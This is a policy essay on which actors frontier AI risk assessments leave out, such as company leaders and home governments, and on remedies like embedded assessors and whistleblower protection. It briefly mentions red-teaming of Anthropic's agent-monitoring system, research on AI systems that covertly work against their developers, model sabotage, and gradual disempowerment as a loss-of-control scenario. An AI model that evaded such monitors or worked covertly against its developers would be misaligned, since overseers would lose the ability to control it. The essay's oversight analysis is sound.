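There is also evidence against this explanation. The EU bans some practices by its own authorities. Anthropic recommends controls on chief executives, including by implication its own. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company also drew red lines in early 2026 on autonomous weapons and "de facto domestic mass surveillance". A company afraid of offending its government probably would not have drawn them. Yet none of the four threat models in its risk report from the same month was about a government misusing a model.

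The omission could also be unintentional, because people who trust their own motives may never think of themselves as attackers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. His first examples are developers' safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks, and how carefully they train their models. In those examples a developer can be careless, but the attacker is someone else. Published documents can't show whether an author was cautious, didn't think of the possibility, or wasn't convinced by it.

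**Assessors may leave out an actor because they think the risk is small.** This is a fair reason to omit a coup by a chief executive, which has never happened with AI and would face serious obstacles, but a poor reason to omit state repression, which already appears in Anthropic's misuse records. The experts in the MIT survey also rated the concentration of power about as severe as weapons and cyberattacks. Assessors who think a risk is small can publish their argument so that critics can challenge it, as Anthropic did in a page arguing that deliberately engineered misalignment was a low risk. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have not published even a page like that about a seizure of power by their own leaders.

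### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Commercial pressure could underlie more than one of these explanations, since criticising a customer may mean losing a contract, and defending against a strong attacker takes money and time. The best public record of that pressure is Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set out the safeguards that each level of model ability would require, and implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not provide them in time. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic removed the language about pausing and turned several of its own commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the protections already in place and promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, though it does not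 treat those goals as binding.

The rewrite changed which actors Anthropic promised to defend against. Security at RAND's SL4, which is meant to stop most state-backed theft, became a recommendation. Anthropic also dropped its promise that, once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, it would explain how it had reduced the risks. It removed references to nuclear and radiological weapons and to cyber operations without explanation, although cyber operations had only been under assessment. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

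Anthropic's main justification is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is sensible for itself and all end up worse off. In an example with invented numbers, one developer is careful and another is careless, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1% if both pause for safety work and 5% if neither does. If only the careful one pauses, the careless one takes the lead and the chance rises to 6%. Both would prefer the 1%, but a careful developer that expects its rival to continue should continue too.

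The argument depends on the 6% figure. If a lone pause reduced the chance to 4%, because it slowed the race or persuaded governments to act, the careful developer should pause whatever its rival did. Nobody has measured either figure. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted wider action, though they doubt Anthropic would ever have paused.

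### The company's defence and its critics

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it on somewhat different grounds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. His main complaint is that Anthropic had made rigid promises about a future it could not predict. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that they would need to protect model weights from state-backed attackers within two years, which would have required a pause that might last years, or restrictions with a similar effect.

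Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against biological and chemical misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that a company that stopped work on the basis of such inconclusive evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm.

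When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard in 2025, it argued that they were not central to the threats it was considering. Karnofsky adds a practical reason. He says staff had disagreed about whether the standard was meant to stop skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, and he believes stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available. The two reasons are compatible, but only the first appears in the changelog.

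Karnofsky wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". He says this is because burdensome rules with small benefits provoke a backlash against safety work, not because he values business goals for their own sake. He has a point, because staff who have to spend months on a safeguard they think pointless may do only what its wording requires. The danger is that a company can easily measure its own pain, while much of the benefit goes to people outside it who have no say in the decision.

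The old policy could also discourage honesty, because a company that must pause when a model crosses a threshold has a reason to decide that the model hasn't crossed it. Looser promises may therefore make it easier to name a dangerous actor. Anthropic can admit that no frontier developer is able to stop the most advanced state attackers partly because the admission no longer obliges it to stop work.

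thezvi answers that almost nothing in the new policy binds the company. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models are safe, but each developer would judge its own argument. He adds that the likeliest situation is a close race with a less careful rival, and that the policy says least about that one. Without a firm commitment to be able to pause, he fears that the company won't be ready to do so even if it wants to.

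Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably, because they prefer an honest account of the constraints to promises that nobody will keep. They object that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework" in most cases. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should press harder for regulation, the usual remedy.

A later event counts against the strongest version of the company's argument. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release after the attack on Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Two weeks is far shorter than the years Karnofsky has in mind, but a leading developer still slowed down without waiting for its rivals, at what it called great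 cost.

Expense explains why assessments leave out foreign states much better than it explains why they leave out company leaders. Controls on a chief executive cost relatively little, so if cost were the only reason, they would be among the first measures a company promised to take on its own.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Clauses that tie safeguards to competitors' behaviour date from the first frameworks. METR's 2023 proposal, which many frameworks draw on, allowed a company to continue if others were creating unacceptable risks, provided it said openly that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency". The second version let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Since February 2026, Anthropic has started from a lower level of safeguards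 and promised more only if rivals do the same or it has a clear lead. Version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2, keeps an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

OpenAI may relax its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

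The Frontier Model Forum explains the choice behind these clauses. A company can compare its model with a fixed standard, which may put it at a disadvantage against careless rivals, or with whatever is already on the market, which may lead to "risk creep". For example, if developers took turns releasing models, each 10% riskier than the last, every increase would look small, but eight releases would more than double the risk. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than its rival should prevent the most severe risk creep.

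These clauses make most sense for outsiders who can switch products. A terrorist who can already get help from one company's model gains little from a second model that offers the same help, so Δp for the second model is close to zero in the formula for added risk. The reasoning fails for people who control a particular model. Another company's chief executive is no less dangerous because a competitor gave its own chief executive unrestricted access. A developer could therefore cite its competitors' practices to justify relaxing a filter on chemistry questions, but it would need a different argument to relax the controls on its own leaders.

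### Gradual disempowerment

Competition might also do great harm without any hostile actor, in which case an assessment has none to leave out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) sets out the best-known version of this argument. People have some influence over large institutions, partly through votes and purchases and partly because those institutions need them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. AI could become a cheaper substitute in each role.

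An employer that keeps people in jobs that AI does better loses business to competitors that use AI, and a government that insists on human officials may fall behind its neighbours. As institutions need people less, strikes and refusals become less effective. The changes can also reinforce each other, because companies that earn most of the income can pay for lobbying, and a state that taxes AI companies instead of wages has less reason to listen to wage earners. Eventually people might be unable to change course, even though nobody planned this and every AI system did what its owner asked.

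An actor-based assessment handles this badly because the number of attempts in the formula for added risk is zero, which makes the whole term zero however large the loss. Under the DHS definitions, the process is closer to an accident than a threat, but there are no past frequencies for estimating its likelihood. The process would probably fail the first half of OpenAI's last criterion because it isn't instantaneous, but it could meet the second half because the result might be irremediable.

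Part of the argument still fits, because a society is easier for a hostile leader to take over when its institutions need fewer people. A plan with five steps, each with an even chance of success, would succeed about 3% of the time. If AI made two of those steps certain by replacing the people who might have refused, the plan would succeed 12.5% of the time. An assessor can therefore include disempowerment as a condition that raises Δp for other actors.

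For the version of the risk with no culprit, Britain's list of chronic risks is a better model than a company framework, because it is meant for slow changes and does not require a probability estimate. Officials could track how much of a state's revenue comes from wages, or how many benefit and policing decisions nobody reviews.

Critics doubt that influence depends so much on being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet political parties compete hard for their votes. Norway was a stable democracy before it found large amounts of oil, and it stayed one after the state came to rely less on taxing its citizens' work. These are good reasons to think strong institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But workers and soldiers expect to become pensioners themselves, and Norway still needed people to staff its police and civil service after it found oil.

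Another objection is that a slow process gives people time to respond. Voters could tax AI companies or reserve certain decisions for humans, and capable AI advisers could warn them early. The reply is that any country that restrained itself would lose ground to its rivals, which is Anthropic's collective action argument applied to states. That makes a response harder, but countries have agreed to costly limits before, such as phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

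The argument may also excuse people who do make choices, such as a board that replaces its staff, a minister who signs the contract for an automated benefits system, or a company that lobbies against a rule that would have kept a human in charge. Perhaps none of them wants people to lose influence, and competition may leave them few alternatives. But an assessor who attributes the whole outcome to "market forces" leaves out some actors who could have been asked to explain their decisions.

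## Consequences of leaving actors out

When an AI company reports that a risk is low, its conclusion applies only to the actors the company considered. Anthropic stayed within this limit by confining its sabotage verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 to harm that comes largely from the model's own actions. But a minister or board member who remembers only the word "low" may think it covers everything that could go wrong with the model.

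Leaving out an actor can make a risk assessment misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the actors in a company's assessment add 0.2 percentage points to the annual chance of a catastrophe, and an actor it leaves out adds 0.3. The company then introduces safeguards that halve the risk it measures. If they don't affect the omitted actor, the total risk from all these actors falls by only a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4 percentage points.

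| Situation (invented figures) | Covered actors | Omitted actor | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new safeguards | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Safeguards halve the covered risk | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Safeguards halve the covered risk but make the omitted actor a third more dangerous | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The company halved the risk it assessed, but total risk fell by only a fifth. If nothing else changed for ten years, the company's figures would imply about a 1% chance of a catastrophe over that time, when the real chance would be about 4%. If the safeguards also raised the risk from the omitted actor by a third, the public would be no safer than before, but the company's figures would still show an improvement.

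The size of the error depends on how large the omitted risk is. If the missing actor added only 0.01 percentage points, halving the covered risk would cut the total by nearly half, and the omission would hardly matter. Nobody knows whether the risk from company leaders and home governments is that small or much larger.

### Security against foreign states

Theft by foreign states is a good test of whether safeguards depend on which actors a risk assessment lists. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). That level should keep out criminal syndicates but not skilled hackers who work for a government.

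| Attacker | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's framework | What the reported level implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups and corporate spies | In scope | External adversaries of unspecified strength | Mostly stopped |
| Sophisticated insiders | Out of scope | Internal adversaries of unspecified skill | Not reliably stopped |
| The most advanced state attackers | Out of scope | External adversaries of unspecified strength | Not stopped |

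Anthropic's reported security level is roughly what you would expect from its list of attackers. OpenAI's is harder to judge because its framework doesn't specify how strong an attacker its security should stop.

Anthropic objects that RAND did the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact level, especially since the sources are anonymous. It is a weaker reason to doubt the conclusion about states, because Anthropic conceded in its August risk report that its security could not stop the most advanced ones. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, also said on the record that neither is "even fully at Rand SL-3".

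Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen thinks better protection would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can access, all of which could slow the development of models. A company that plans only for criminals has little reason to take these measures.

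A company can leave states out of its security standard and still work to defend against them. Anthropic says it is investing heavily in stronger defences, and both companies have recruited from US intelligence to counter state espionage, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). But outsiders cannot easily tell whether such efforts are enough when the company has not committed to a level of protection.

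States also have a new reason to break in. According to Mehta, US officials recently revealed that both companies had developed software that could break certain encryption standards. A state that stole a model to break encryption would also get the model's biological abilities, even if, as Anthropic has argued, states are not prioritising the theft of those abilities.

Weak attackers may also be stronger than the frameworks assume. RAND uses people and money to classify attackers, but a team of three with a capable model may be able to do work that used to require ten people. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI, though their success doesn't show that they could have taken model weights.

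### Project Glasswing and the cost of secrecy

A safeguard against one actor can make another more powerful. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. This programme, Project Glasswing, kept the model away from most criminals, but it also gave those few organisations an ability that everyone else lacked.

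The case for doing this is good. Fortune (2026) describes the danger that attackers without much technical skill could use such models to strike thousands of systems at once, including banks, power grids and hospitals. Defenders need time to find and repair flaws before that happens. Much of the benefit also reaches people outside the chosen organisations, because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. The research group Epoch AI partly supported the company's alarm in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

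The restriction was also partly temporary. In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which has the same weights as the newer Mythos 5 but broader filters, and kept Mythos 5 for invited users.

Unauthorized people can still gain access to restricted models. The Next Web reports that a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of the gap from an outside tip and closed it the same day, and nobody took the model weights.

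Foreign governments may also regard an American company's restricted model as a threat. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security named Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model as risks to his country's critical infrastructure. The minister did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

The argument for Glasswing is much weaker for other abilities. Software companies can patch flaws, but no similar fix protects a population from surveillance, and a lead in automated AI research benefits mainly whoever has it. Restricting those abilities to a few users protects the public from thieves and criminals but not from those users. Forethought's proposals for shared access and jointly reviewed logs would reduce that danger, as would an end date for each restriction.

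Other common safeguards involve similar trade-offs:

| Safeguard | Whom it hinders | Whom it may help | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release | Criminals and terrorists | The developer and its chosen partners | Others lack the same ability |
| Fewer employees with access to the best models | Spies and thieves | Company leaders | Fewer people can notice misuse |
| Removing secrets from outside reviews | Rival companies | Company leaders | Outsiders see less of the evidence |
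| Keeping customers' data for longer | Hackers who spread their requests over time | The home government | It has more records to demand |

METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible precaution against rivals, but it means the public has to take more of METR's conclusions on trust.

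Developers can still have good reasons for secrecy. An unrestricted release of Mythos would have helped criminals immediately, whereas the danger from Glasswing's partners was mostly hypothetical. But an assessor who considers only criminals will record the benefit of a restriction without the risks it creates.

### Who can stop a developer's leaders

Whether insiders are dangerous depends partly on who can overrule them. Anthropic described its arrangements for this in October, when it filed to go public. The table draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

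| Group | Formal power |
|---|---|
| The seven co-founders, through one jointly held share | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the directors whom the trust does not choose |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through another share | Electing and removing a majority of the board |
| Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| Public shareholders | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote, which they share with other holders of ordinary voting stock |

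Founder control is common in technology companies. Lichtenberg notes that 15 of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's arrangement is more unusual because it gives a majority of the board to people with no financial stake in the company.

The founders' share modestly limits the power of any one founder. If most of the seven cannot agree how to use it, its votes follow the split among the ordinary voting shares, so chief executive Dario Amodei cannot control it alone. But public shareholders have little chance of outvoting founders who agree. The founders keep this power even if they give away most of their wealth, and lose it only after the holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days.

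The trust could do more, because a board majority can dismiss a chief executive. Its four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) considers the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and adds that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

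The information Anthropic's trustees receive may matter as much as their votes. The company's risk reports have no threat model about its own leaders, so the trustees have no regular assessment to help them decide when to act against a chief executive who misuses a model.

Employees are often the first to see misconduct, but outsiders can find it hard to judge disputes between employees and management, as a case at OpenAI shows. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

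The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public accounts don't settle who is right. A company that foreign spies are trying to penetrate has good reason to enforce its rules on secrets, even against people with good intentions. But whatever OpenAI's motives were, the dismissals could discourage others from reporting misuse. An employee who suspects an executive of misusing a model would now have to consider whether they could be fired for telling an outside evaluator.

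### Published exclusions and embedded assessors

The easiest remedy is for every assessment to list the actors it leaves out. Each entry would say why the actor was excluded, when the assessor will reconsider, and which other body has agreed to take responsibility for that actor. Others could then challenge the list, though it would not make anyone safer by itself.

Someone independent also has to check what companies write. Embedded assessors can do this from inside a developer, with access similar to an employee's. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that nuclear power, banking and meat production already have on-site inspections. In the first pilot in AI, one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

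The practice has since grown quickly. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

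Embedded assessment has so far focused mostly on misaligned AI, the actor that frameworks already cover in most detail. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the monitoring and restriction of AI agents and with model alignment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concentrates on AI systems that covertly work against their developers. These are reasonable starting points after the attack on Hugging Face. But an assessor with an employee's access could also find out who can run a model without safeguards, whether executives appear in the logs, and who can delete the logs. Charnock and colleagues want later assessments to cover more areas, though they do not specifically propose these checks.

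Checks on leaders would need different reporting rules. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a senior employee responsible for safety should review the findings, and that serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body. If the concern is about the chief executive, assessors should be able to skip the senior employee. Internal auditors, who in other industries usually report to a committee of the board, could also do some of the checking. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI companies could set them up.

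Funding independent evaluators is also difficult. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators and no standard for what they should see or report. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill for access may hesitate to ask about that developer's leaders, even if the developer pays it nothing. A levy on all large developers, paid into a fund that none of them controls, would reduce the financial part of the problem.

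### Whistleblowers and risks from governments

Embedded assessors would learn more if employees could speak to them safely. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company, but it does not give the same protection to those who report to an outside evaluator. Because the law's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover an executive's plan to seize power, an employee who reported such a plan might have to rely on other laws for protection.

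Legislators could add approved assessors to the list of protected recipients. This change would not protect an employee who gave secrets to a journalist or a competitor, and companies could require the assessors to pass security checks. It would also make the rules clearer in a dispute like the one at OpenAI.

Risks from governments need a separate body to assess them, such as a legislature's own auditors with access to classified uses of AI. Government testing bodies are better suited to checking companies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in comments on a proposed US framework, suggests that government-run assessments could be faster than building a private industry of assessors. It also notes that the government evaluator in that proposal could not block a release, and that developers could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline.

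An official watchdog also needs protection from the people it watches. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counter-terrorism programmes for their effects on privacy. In January 2025, President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it too few members to do much of its work. A body would be harder to disable like this if it reported to the legislature and the executive could not dismiss its members.

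### Objections to a longer list

One objection to including more actors is that the list would never end. A company could spend years on disgruntled suppliers and religious movements while it neglected biological weapons. Anthropic keeps its own list short for a similar reason. But an assessor can consider an actor in a paragraph, without running a trial. A reasonable rule would require that paragraph only for actors who have a realistic way to use, steal or control the model, and save expensive tests for those who could do the most damage.

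Politicised assessments are a more serious danger. China's minister of state security began his list of AI risks with threats to political and ideological security, and blamed "hostile forces and individuals with ulterior motives" for spreading rumours. A government that can add actors to an official list can use it to target critics. Assessors can limit this danger by describing conduct and access rather than beliefs. For example, an inspector can check who fits the description "anyone who can order an unrestricted model without a second approval", which applies equally to people of every party.

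The objection that companies have no mandate to judge elected governments has already come up in practice. When Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop its red lines on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a federal court in California ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

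The ruling does not give a private company a mandate to set military policy, but when a government punishes a supplier for refusing, other suppliers have a reason to keep quiet. A company can avoid much of the difficulty by assessing what any government could do with its models and letting elected legislators decide which uses to forbid.
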